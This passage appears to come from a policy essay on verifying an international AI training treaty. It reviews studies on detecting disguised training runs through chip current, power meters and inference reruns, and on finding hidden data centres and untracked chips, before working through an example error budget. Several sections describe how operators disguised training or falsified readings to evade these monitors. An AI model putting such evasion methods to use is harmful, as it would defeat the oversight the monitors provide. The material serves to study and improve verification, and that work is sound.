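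| Kimpson and colleagues | Data centre's meter (simulated) | At least 96% without disguise | 1%, chosen in advance | Five-minute window |

### From windows to days

An hour contains 120 half-minute windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06% per window, a compliant chip would trigger an average of 3.7 false alarms an hour. The errors probably cluster in certain tasks, so some chips would trigger alarms constantly and others never.

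Rahman and Tajdari also report that 97% of the windows their classifier flagged were training. Their error rates imply that training made up more than half of the windows in the test. If it made up only 1%, about a quarter of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

At the data centre's meter, a 1% false alarm probability per five-minute window comes to about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one running test. For each window they calculated p, the share of innocent windows that would look at least as suspicious, and converted it to a score:

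e = 1 / (2√p)

The test multiplies the scores together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1,000. A window with p = 1% scores 5, so five such windows in a row are enough. A window with p = 50% scores 0.7, which lowers the product. Because an innocent window scores 1 on average, the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 at an innocent site, however long the monitor watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

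The guarantee holds only if false signals in different windows are independent. A real data centre might run the same unusual but innocent job for weeks, and the product would then keep growing.

### Disguised training

All of these researchers also tested whether they could detect training that an operator had disguised as something else. Rahman and Tajdari did so in five rounds, inventing new disguises each time and then retraining the classifier on them. Before retraining, the classifier detected some disguises less than 10% of the time. After retraining, it detected every disguise it had been trained on.

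A treaty monitor would also face disguises it had not seen. To estimate how well it would do, the researchers left one family of disguises at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family. Accuracy averaged 92% over all 20 families but was below 90% for five of them. The classifier did worst on disguises from an evader who had studied its inner workings, detecting them 43% to 87% of the time. Later papers sometimes confuse these figures. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, give 98.2% as the average across the 20 families, but that is the original paper's figure for accuracy over all the data.

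The classifier did much better when training was spread over several chips, detecting each disguise at least 99.6% of the time. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so this may be the more relevant result, though the tests used no more than eight.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to disguise training. A classifier trained on three of the disguises detected the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth was one particular disguise, which it detected only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for a brief trace training leaves in the electrical current raised detection of that disguise to at least 98%. They chose the lowest threshold for the rule that added no false alarms on the recordings used to set it. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule did add false alarms.

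In the simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and their detector caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of them. The strongest disguise they found hid 73% of windows. After a full day, the running test had still missed 13% of 200 disguised runs. If each of the day's 288 windows had given an independent 27% chance of detection, almost no run would have escaped. But a run that evades detection in one window tends to evade it in the next, so longer monitoring catches most violators quickly and misses the rest. Nearly all of the runs that escaped looked so much like innocent activity that the test would not have flagged them however long it ran.

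Disguising training also makes it less efficient. In an experiment with a very small model, the strongest disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. A government might accept this, but it would then need more chips or more time, and both raise the risk of exposure.

The researchers invented these disguises themselves during short projects. A state could spend years developing disguises and testing them against its own copy of the monitor, so detection rates would probably be lower against a determined state. However, each study relied on one kind of sensor, and an inspector could combine several.

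### Permitted work that looks like a violation

A false alarm rate depends on which innocent activities the researchers included. Kimpson showed this by running two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published on his own recordings, which came from the same chip model and type of probe. The two gave very different results, which an inspector could not have predicted from the classifiers alone. One, which had been trained on examples of disguised training, caught all three hidden runs in one test but also flagged every window in which the chip was reading a user's prompt, a normal part of inference. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

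Kimpson's own monitor does not need to recognise training, but inspectors must first record every kind of permitted work. He tested it on one small model doing three kinds of work, and did not test how the recordings would scale to a commercial data centre, which serves many models under changing demand. The recordings also have to cover several days. When he built the reference from about four minutes of text generation, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same task on other days.

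His result of one false alarm in 8.8 hours is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms while it was generating text, but a test that short is compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour.

Faulty reference recordings can also set the threshold too high without inspectors noticing. This happened in the version of Kimpson's monitor that missed all 188 hidden episodes. He suggests that inspectors regularly run known training to check that the monitor flags it. In his test, the working monitor flagged all of this training and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. A monitor that passes this check can still miss a hidden run, because it may detect only ordinary training. But the check gives inspectors some of the feedback that banks get from their customers and that treaty monitors usually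 lack.

Kimpson and colleagues warn that some innocent work has a rhythm like training at the level of the whole data centre. Servers that only read prompts and bulk tests of a finished model may both produce this rhythm. An agreement might also allow small training runs, and the researchers' detector would pick those up without showing how large they were.

### Trusting the sensor

The error rates for the chip's own readings apply only if the readings are genuine. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so an operator who can falsify them can defeat the classifier however accurate it is. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real system would need a tamper-resistant way to take the readings, a secure channel to send them and protection for the monitoring software. Falsification is less of a problem when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the customers do not control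 the hardware.

An external probe belongs to the inspector and does not rely on the operator's software, but inspectors need physical access to install it and probably a continuous presence to guard it. A meter for the whole building is easier to install and protect, although it measures many chips together. The meter can be simple, since two readings a second were enough in the simulations, but one reading a second cut detection to 33%.

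### How much computation can a power meter miss?

Treaty limits are usually amounts of computation, so an inspector may need to know how much computation a data centre did as well as what kind. Every operation uses energy, so the inspector might be able to estimate the total from an electricity bill. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how precise such an estimate could be.

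The difficulty is that the same declared work can use different amounts of energy, depending on how the operator runs it. Suppose that honest work could plausibly use anything from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours. If it actually used 80, another 20 could go to secret work without arousing suspicion. The most that an operator can hide is roughly

energy the inspector cannot rule out / lowest energy cost of a hidden operation,

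up to the limit of what the machine has time to do.

The researchers measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector using the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips handle some number formats faster than others. This is a cautious upper bound, but the researchers also found a way to run the chip that hid at least 41%. If the inspector could repeat the declared work under the same conditions and impose further restrictions, the upper bound fell to 5.9%.

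Even a hidden share of 5.9% could matter. At their peak rate, 10,000 H100 chips can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the A100 result carried over to them, about 2 × 10^25 of those operations could be hidden, which exceeds two of the four training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list. The analysis also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran.

### Checking declared work by running it again

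An inspector can test that last assumption by repeating some of the work on a trusted computer. The inspector can't require an exact match, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even with all deliberate randomness switched off.

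Their method compares the answers token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, a model gives each candidate a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest. If the provider and the verifier use the same random numbers, they should nearly always choose the same token, and in the tests they did so over 98% of the time. When they differ, the verifier calculates

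gap = adjusted score of the verifier's token − adjusted score of the provider's token.

Rounding errors usually produce small gaps, while a different model produces larger ones. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs would produce.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. They scored the method by the area under the part of the ROC curve where the false alarm rate is below 1%, scaled so that 1 is perfect. When a provider secretly used a compressed version of the model, the score exceeded 0.999 after only 300 tokens (a few paragraphs). Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the provider also sent a short summary of the model's internal calculations, detecting the compressed version took only two tokens.

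These results are weaker when honest providers use different equipment. For the largest model, the two smallest changes were hard to tell from innocent variation when the honest group included several types of chip. One widely used software package differed from the others by about as much as one of the violations did, so the researchers left it out of their main honest group. A treaty monitor that did the same might wrongly flag honest users of that package. The verifier could detect even the smallest changes when it used the same chips and software as the provider, which is an argument for a treaty to standardise both.

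For tasks with several steps, where answers vary more, *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes running a step several times and accepting the declared result if its median difference from the reruns is within a tolerance. With only one rerun, honest work could be rejected or dishonest work accepted by chance. More reruns remove the effect of chance, but they can't correct a tolerance that is too loose or too strict.

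Karvonen and colleagues designed their method mainly to check that AI providers deliver the model they promise, so the violations in their tests are mostly shortcuts in inference. The error rates do not apply to checking a training run. A successful match also cannot prove that the chips did nothing else, so an inspector would still need the power meter.

### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

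None of these sensors helps with a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the outward signs of a site fade as it shrinks:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Very few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
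| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 chips needs about 2,000 square metres of floor. About 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers on a building this small stands out. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The only measured error rates they give for satellite images come from a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a rate, since a classifier that missed only half of small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret without the number of sites. If there were 20, for example, a classifier that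 missed one in ten would have a 12% chance of finding them all.

Koopmanschap and Barten give no false alarm rate for the classifier, so it is unclear how many factories and hospitals an inspector would have to visit for each real data centre. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt boundary rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The analysis also covered sites that nobody was trying to hide. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if a government actively concealed it.

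### Searching the electricity grid

Electricity records may reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) looked for clusters of 16 H100 chips in the United States, the largest size that would not have to be registered under one draft treaty. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, but most of them use far less at night than during the day.

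Parshall counted how many ordinary buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts have a load as steady as a cluster's. Six of 796 real buildings did (0.8%), compared with about 7.5 of 492,000 (0.002%) in a computer model of the national building stock. At the first rate, 492,000 buildings would produce about 3,700 false alarms rather than about eight. The real buildings were a convenience sample and may not be typical, but the model may leave out the unusual buildings that cause false alarms. Both figures exclude buildings between 25 and 50 kilowatts, where a 16-chip cluster with its own meter would fall.

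Utilities have found loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they did so at about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared the electricity it sent down each line with the amount customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. The case shows that a search on this scale is practical. But a data centre that paid for its electricity would leave no gap between the two amounts, so inspectors would have to rely on its steady load to find it.

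A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger electricity user would not show up in this way, so inspectors would have to visit sites in person. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are big enough to conceal 16 chips. If inspectors chose among them at random, they would need the following number of visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years:

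| Size of the secret training run | Clusters of 16 chips needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

As with the IAEA's containers, a larger violation is easier to find because it involves more places. The American workplace safety agency already makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large bureaucracy could manage even the first figure. In the least favourable arrangement Parshall considered, however, the three figures rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800. They are also based on inspectors always finding a cluster when they visit a site that has one. If inspectors overlooked half of them, they would need about twice as many visits.

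All of this applies to a private group hiding from its own government. Parshall assumes that data from the grid is trustworthy and excludes sites that generate their own power. A government running a secret programme could alter or withhold this data, and foreign inspectors would need its consent to make thousands of random visits.

### Chips without a known owner

Inspectors could also start from the number of chips that factories have produced and work out where they all went. The research group Epoch AI has attempted this from public information, and Koopmanschap and Barten summarise the results:

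| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total worldwide | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, but not to a company | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres, which used satellite images, building permits and company documents, located only about 15% of the chips. The survey covered only sites large and visible enough to verify from public sources, so the rest are not necessarily hidden.

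Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Governments could reduce the number unaccounted for by requiring companies to open their sales records. New chips are easier to track because a handful of firms make nearly all of the advanced components, but records of older chips would still contain errors. If the count missed 1% of chips, about 200,000 would be unrecorded, enough to fill 20 data centres with 10,000 chips each.

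## What error budget could an AI treaty live with?

Whether 200,000 unrecorded chips would matter depends on what a treaty forbids and how quickly its members could react. Nobody has agreed on an error budget for an AI treaty, but we can work through an example. The calculation needs the size of a serious violation, the time available to catch it, the number of mistaken referrals governments would tolerate, and the chance of a miss. Some inputs come from measurements or published proposals, and others are guesses that negotiators would have to replace.

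### The size of a serious violation

The strictest limit comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and their paper includes the full text of a draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Smaller runs, down to 10^22 FLOP, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre:

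| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Bans processing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The bans set limits on training compute that differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they call their numbers best guesses. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. A secret run just over a limit of 10^24 FLOP would probably have produced a model no better than those.

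Breaking the limit is therefore not always a militarily significant violation. The safety margin between the legal limit and the dangerous level is of unknown size. The example below cautiously assumes that one complete run at the limit is significant.

### How quickly a violator could finish

An H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format. Assume that training makes good use of 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Then

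time to reach the limit = limit / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

| H100 chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

A violator might compute faster. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and chips running at 50% of their peak speed, which makes each chip about 2.5 times as fast. At that speed, 10,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. The 16 chips that the draft lets people keep outside monitored sites would need two years instead of five.

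A monitor also has to notice a run early enough for someone to stop it. Under the draft, a government that receives a question has five days to explain itself. If the treaty's council then orders an inspection, the government has another 24 hours to open the site. That makes six days, even if the council decides instantly. Subtracting those days from the length of the run, as in the earlier missile example, leaves the monitor 23 days to notice 10,000 chips heading for 10^25 FLOP. The same chips would reach 10^24 FLOP before the explanation was due, so the monitor could not notice that run early enough. If the council skipped the question and demanded access at once, the monitor would have about two days to notice the smaller run.

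The timeliness goal thus depends largely on the limit. At every size in the table, a one-month goal, like the IAEA's for separated plutonium, would be short enough for a 10^27 limit but too long for a 10^24 limit.

A speed limit helps by setting a minimum for these times. At Aguirre's maximum speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes at least 116 days, and at Miotti and colleagues' maximum it takes more than three years. A violator could also break the speed limit, but would need a larger cluster, which is harder to hide.

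A safety margin also gives governments time to respond. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP but danger begins at 10^26. A violator with 10,000 chips would exceed the limit on the third day and reach the dangerous level after nine and a half months. The low limit doesn't slow the run, but it lets other governments prove a violation long before the harm. This is probably the best argument for a limit that looks too strict.

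### False alarms from a million chips

Suppose that the treaty's members run a million chips in declared data centres, about 5% of the frontier AI chips in the world, and that all of them are obeying the rules. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the 30-second windows in which a chip was doing something other than training. A day has 2,880 such windows, so at that rate the monitor would receive

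1,000,000 × 2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 88 million

false alerts a day, or 32 billion a year. If governments will tolerate one mistaken referral a year, the later stages can let through only one false alert in 32 billion.

If the errors were independent, the monitor could easily cut false alarms to about 0.8 a year across the million chips by waiting for eight flags in a row from the same chip, which takes four minutes. Undisguised training would still set off the alarm almost at once, because the classifier flags 98.9% of its windows.

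In practice, many of the errors would come from particular jobs. If a company rents 1,000 chips for an innocent simulation that the classifier always mistakes for training, those chips send 2.88 million alerts a day, and every one passes the eight-in-a-row test. Averaging over a week or a month does not help, because the error is the same in every window.

It makes more sense to count suspicious jobs than suspicious windows, since one explanation can clear all the alerts from a job. Assume that the million chips are in 100 data centres and that each centre runs one misleading job a week. The monitor then has 5,200 cases a year to resolve, and its checks must clear all but one of them. For example:

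| Stage | Innocent cases cleared | Innocent cases left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping alerts by job | – | 5,200 |
| Comparing the job with the operator's declaration and rerunning a sample | 99% | 52 |
| Review by analysts with data from a different sensor | 98% | 1 |

The number of misleading jobs and both clearance rates are assumptions. The two checks' errors also have to be independent. Together, the checks will wrongly clear about 10% of real violations if each one wrongly clears 5% of those it reviews.

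One mistaken referral a year may be stricter than necessary. START's commission issued about six agreements and joint statements a year, so governments can evidently handle regular questions. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If governments accepted 20 mistaken referrals a year, the checks would need to clear all but one in every 260 cases.

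The drawback is that a smaller share of referrals would be right. Suppose that a real violation occurs once every ten years and the monitor refers it 90% of the time. With one mistaken referral a year, about 8% of referrals concern a real violation. With 20 mistaken referrals a year, the share falls to 0.4%. Under the cost rule, a question is then worth asking only if a miss is more than about 220 times as harmful as a needless question. Someone who thinks a secret run could be catastrophic would readily accept that ratio.

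The cap on inspections also means that mistaken referrals in one country could use up its 20 inspections and leave none for a real violation there. A government that planned to cheat could even use up the quota deliberately by running innocent jobs that look like training.

False findings should be much rarer than mistaken referrals. If inspections wrongly confirmed one mistaken referral in 100, one mistaken referral a year would lead to one false finding a century on average, and 20 a year would lead to one every five years.

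### Misses at hidden sites

At a hidden data centre, the monitor would have to rely on satellites, informants and intelligence agencies, which may need months. Assume that they have a 20% chance of finding a hidden site in any month, independently of other months. Over a year, the chance of finding it is

1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 93%.

The same monitor is useless against a short run:

| Length of the run | Chance of detection before it ends |
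|---|---|
| 2.9 days | 2% |
| 29 days | 19% |
| 9.5 months | 88% |
| 1 year | 93% |

A 2% chance of detection would deter only a state that expected a penalty almost 50 times as large as its gain. To have a 90% chance of catching a three-day run before it finished, the monitor would need a 55% chance of detecting it each day.

However, a hidden site takes longer to build than to use. The violator has to obtain chips, connect a power supply, install cooling and recruit staff. If this work takes a year and carries the same 20% monthly risk of exposure, the monitor has a 93% chance of finding the site before training begins. Governments should therefore count the time available to detect a hidden site from the start of construction.

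This works less well for a site that a government finished before joining the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty tracks every new chip, finding hidden ones is mainly a problem in the treaty's first months. A violator with a finished site could use it during those months, before the search had made much progress.

The 93% also assumes that a site still has a 20% chance of being found each month, however long it has stayed hidden. Suppose instead that half of all hidden sites are carelessly hidden and have a 40% chance of being found each month, while the other half are hidden too well to ever be found. The average chance in the first month is still 20%, but the monitor finds only 50% of sites within a year.

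At declared sites, by contrast, sensors can flag ordinary training within minutes, so even a three-day run is long enough to catch. The danger is that the operator disguises the run well enough to escape detection, as happened with 13% of the disguised runs that Kimpson and colleagues simulated.

### An example budget

With a limit of 10^25 FLOP and a violator that has 10,000 chips, these figures give the following budget:

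| Item | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Significant violation | One run of 10^25 FLOP | Published proposal, treated here as the point of danger |
| Time for detection once the run starts | 23 days | Assumed chip speed and the draft treaty's deadlines |
| False alerts | 88 million a day | Laboratory error rate applied to a million chips |
| Mistaken referrals | 1 a year | Chosen target; needs checks that nobody has tested at this scale |
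| False findings | 1 a century | Assumed accuracy of inspections |
| Misses at declared sites | About 10%, plus disguised runs that never raise an alert | Assumed losses in the later checks |
| Misses at hidden sites, search starting with the run | 84% | Assumed 20% monthly chance |
| Misses at hidden sites, search starting a year earlier | 7% | Same assumption |

The last two rows matter most and have the weakest support, because the 20% monthly detection rate is an assumption. If the rate were 10%, the monitor would miss 28% of sites in a year instead of 7%. By contrast, engineers could measure most of the false alarm figures by running the sensors in a few commercial data centres.

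### Is one miss too many?

Scher and colleagues would not accept a 7% chance of missing a project that could produce a superintelligence. They write that such a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and their draft defines a superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They consider a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. They also note that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring them.

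They do not expect perfect detection either. Their draft is meant to make each miss less dangerous by setting a low training limit, moving chips into monitored sites and banning research that would make training more efficient. Operators must switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. They would still let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, because they think that what such a small cluster can train in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk. So they also have an error budget, which tolerates small violations but almost no large ones.

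This position makes false findings more dangerous. As a last resort, the draft allows a member to sabotage or bomb data centres if there is "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Under the cost rule, a government that equates a miss with extinction should act even when guilt is very unlikely, so most of its targets would be innocent. The draft requires members to try sanctions and other measures first, except in emergencies. A three-day run would surely count as an emergency, so governments could skip the slower steps when they had the least time to check the evidence. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much harm a false finding can do.

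Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about detection. They deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
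- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

They conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

Their conclusion is about feasibility and does not include a detection probability. They point out that no treaty in history has been perfectly verifiable, and leave politicians to decide how much certainty is enough. If a foolproof system covered 80% of a country's chips, they say, the importance of the other 20% would depend on the purpose of the agreement. For a country with a million chips, the arithmetic above implies that the uncovered 200,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours but would need almost five months to reach 10^27. This gap in coverage could therefore ruin a treaty that sets its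 limit at the lower figure but be tolerable in one that sets it at the higher.

Baker and colleagues also expect verification to become feasible, but they analyse projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their work does not show that anyone could catch a three-day run. They expect that states could get around the technical parts of their six-layer system until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

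One can hold both views, believing that verification is feasible for a training run that takes months and that one miss would be a disaster. Together, these beliefs favour a treaty that starts early, while dangerous training still takes a long time. Aaron Scher is an author of both the draft treaty and the report by Harack and colleagues, though the report says that its authors do not all endorse every claim.

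### A treaty that only gives warning

Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, but the agreement would forbid large undeclared runs so that neither government's progress would surprise the other.

A miss would do less harm under this arrangement, because the country that missed a run would lose some time to react but would still have its own AI programme and could try to catch up. A 20% or 30% chance of a miss might therefore be acceptable, provided that the warning usually came before the run was finished. Mistaken referrals might also do less harm, because the first question would be whether a company had forgotten to file a declaration.

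All of this depends on a small lead in AI being temporary. Daley acknowledges that if the first country to reach some level of AI gained a lasting advantage, the leading country would have little reason to join a treaty. A missed violation could then be as serious as Scher and colleagues fear. Warning also does little for a country that cannot respond. If its rival is a year ahead and a training run lasts a month, learning of the run on the first day may not change the outcome.

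### Better evidence exposes more secrets

Collecting more evidence can reduce both misses and false alarms, but the access this requires can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this tradeoff is a major reason why arms control is rare. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to assure the inspecting state that its rival is complying and still safe for the state it inspects, and for some weapons no such level exists.

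Harack and colleagues say that the conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it is irrelevant to the treaty, and how much spies already know. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would learn about his personal security arrangements. An army may likewise not want a rival to know where its AI chips are. The conflict is mild when a rival's spies already know everything an inspection would reveal.

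Daley describes work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has few civilian uses, so satellites can count silos without anyone entering a base. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. To find out which, an inspector may have to look at a company's trade secrets. AI data centres resemble both in some ways. They are large and use a great deal of power, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

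Power meters show how the conflict affects an error budget. Harack and colleagues report that readings taken 1,000 times a second from a single chip can leak the data it is processing, while combined readings from many chips do not pose the same risk. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second from a whole data centre, so a fairly safe sensor may be enough to detect a large, undisguised run. To catch disguised or smaller runs, an inspector might want readings from individual chips, which could expose more secret data.

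Harack and colleagues suggest sending sensitive records to a neutral data centre that both governments have checked. Software there would examine the records and report only whether the rules had been followed, so neither government would see the other's data. This could ease the conflict considerably, but a yes-or-no answer depends on a threshold. Before the system started, the two governments would have to agree on that threshold, and therefore on an error budget, and neither could later inspect a borderline case and decide for itself.

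### When demands for certainty feed on themselves

Daley argues that these problems can form a loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the other country point to this doubt and call for a stricter standard. That standard requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

Better AI software can find more violations from the same data, but it can also extract more secrets. A series of reports that each reveal little could together show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. Governments must also worry about what future software might learn from data they hand over today. In Daley's view, a technically better monitor can therefore make agreement harder.

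The argument is plausible, but the loop is not inevitable. In the INF talks, where access was mutual, American fear of Soviet spying lowered the demand for certainty. The loop is more likely when the people demanding more inspections would not have to accept inspections themselves, or when they want the talks to fail.

Daley proposes two ways to slow it. Engineers should test how much a monitoring system reveals beyond compliance, including what someone could learn by combining many reports. Independent teams should also test the ways of cheating that critics worry about, under conditions both sides accept beforehand, and publish their results with a margin of error. Publishing an error budget that states the chance of missing a violation might also help, because a critic would have to argue that the number was wrong or too high, rather than just describe a possible way to cheat. But an official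 number is also easy to attack, as Harold Brown observed about the supposed gap in monitoring bomb material.

### A budget that expires

Any budget based on computation will become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. If that continues, the treaty's limit on computation must fall just as fast to keep the same capability out of reach.

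After one year, the run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips would then take ten days, and after two years it would take three. Because the response takes six days, the time left for detection would shrink from 23 days to less than four after one year, and to nothing after two. A safety margin of 100 would last a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models brought a sevenfold saving on its own.

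The violator could instead keep the run at 29 days and use fewer chips, about 1,100 after two years and 120 after four. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first for this reason. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the power that 100 chips need, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent data centres would raise 17 to 66 false alarms if it checked those above 10 megawatts, and 500 to 1,500 if it checked all those above 0.1 megawatts.

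Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones will remain effective for longer, because inspectors can check known chips one by one and only a few companies make the key components. A treaty that began with a good count of existing chips would therefore lose effectiveness more slowly than one that relied on finding hidden buildings.

The draft's ban on research into more efficient training is meant to slow the decline. Inspectors would enforce it by interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so the task may be manageable. But the ban needs its own error budget, and it would be much harder to measure how often an interviewer misses a forbidden experiment than how often a power meter misses a training run.

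A training limit can also miss progress that needs no new training. Daley notes that a finished model can gain abilities by using more computation on each answer. He treats large training runs as a useful warning sign for now and expects what governments monitor to change.

### Who would set the numbers?

Under the draft treaty, a technical body would choose the verification methods, and in practice this would determine many of the error rates. Its director could change the training limit or the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

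Emergency powers make sense when the right limit could change within a year, but the veto creates a serious gap. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, and the draft does not exclude a member under suspicion. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the council. Both countries would also run their own intelligence operations, so a veto would not keep a violation secret, but it would remove inspection as a step between suspicion and confrontation.

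Past treaties suggest that politics will matter as much as danger when governments set an AI treaty's error budget. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. START scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention only 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of US–Soviet treaties to the two rivals having equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks from each other. The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, and they measure how inspections were designed rather than how many violations they caught. If the pattern holds, a treaty between the United States and China could have a tighter error budget than one among many countries.

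Researchers and campaigners, not governments, proposed all four training limits. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. In August 2026 Daley still treated a monitoring agreement between the United States and China as hypothetical, and did not claim that there were terms both could accept. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether officials have since discussed a limit on training.

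Technical work does not have to wait for them. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. He thinks AI is moving too fast for a programme that long, and suggests short rounds of tests, which could begin separately in each country or through unofficial contacts. The results could replace some of the guesses in the example budget, starting with how often ordinary commercial work looks like forbidden training.
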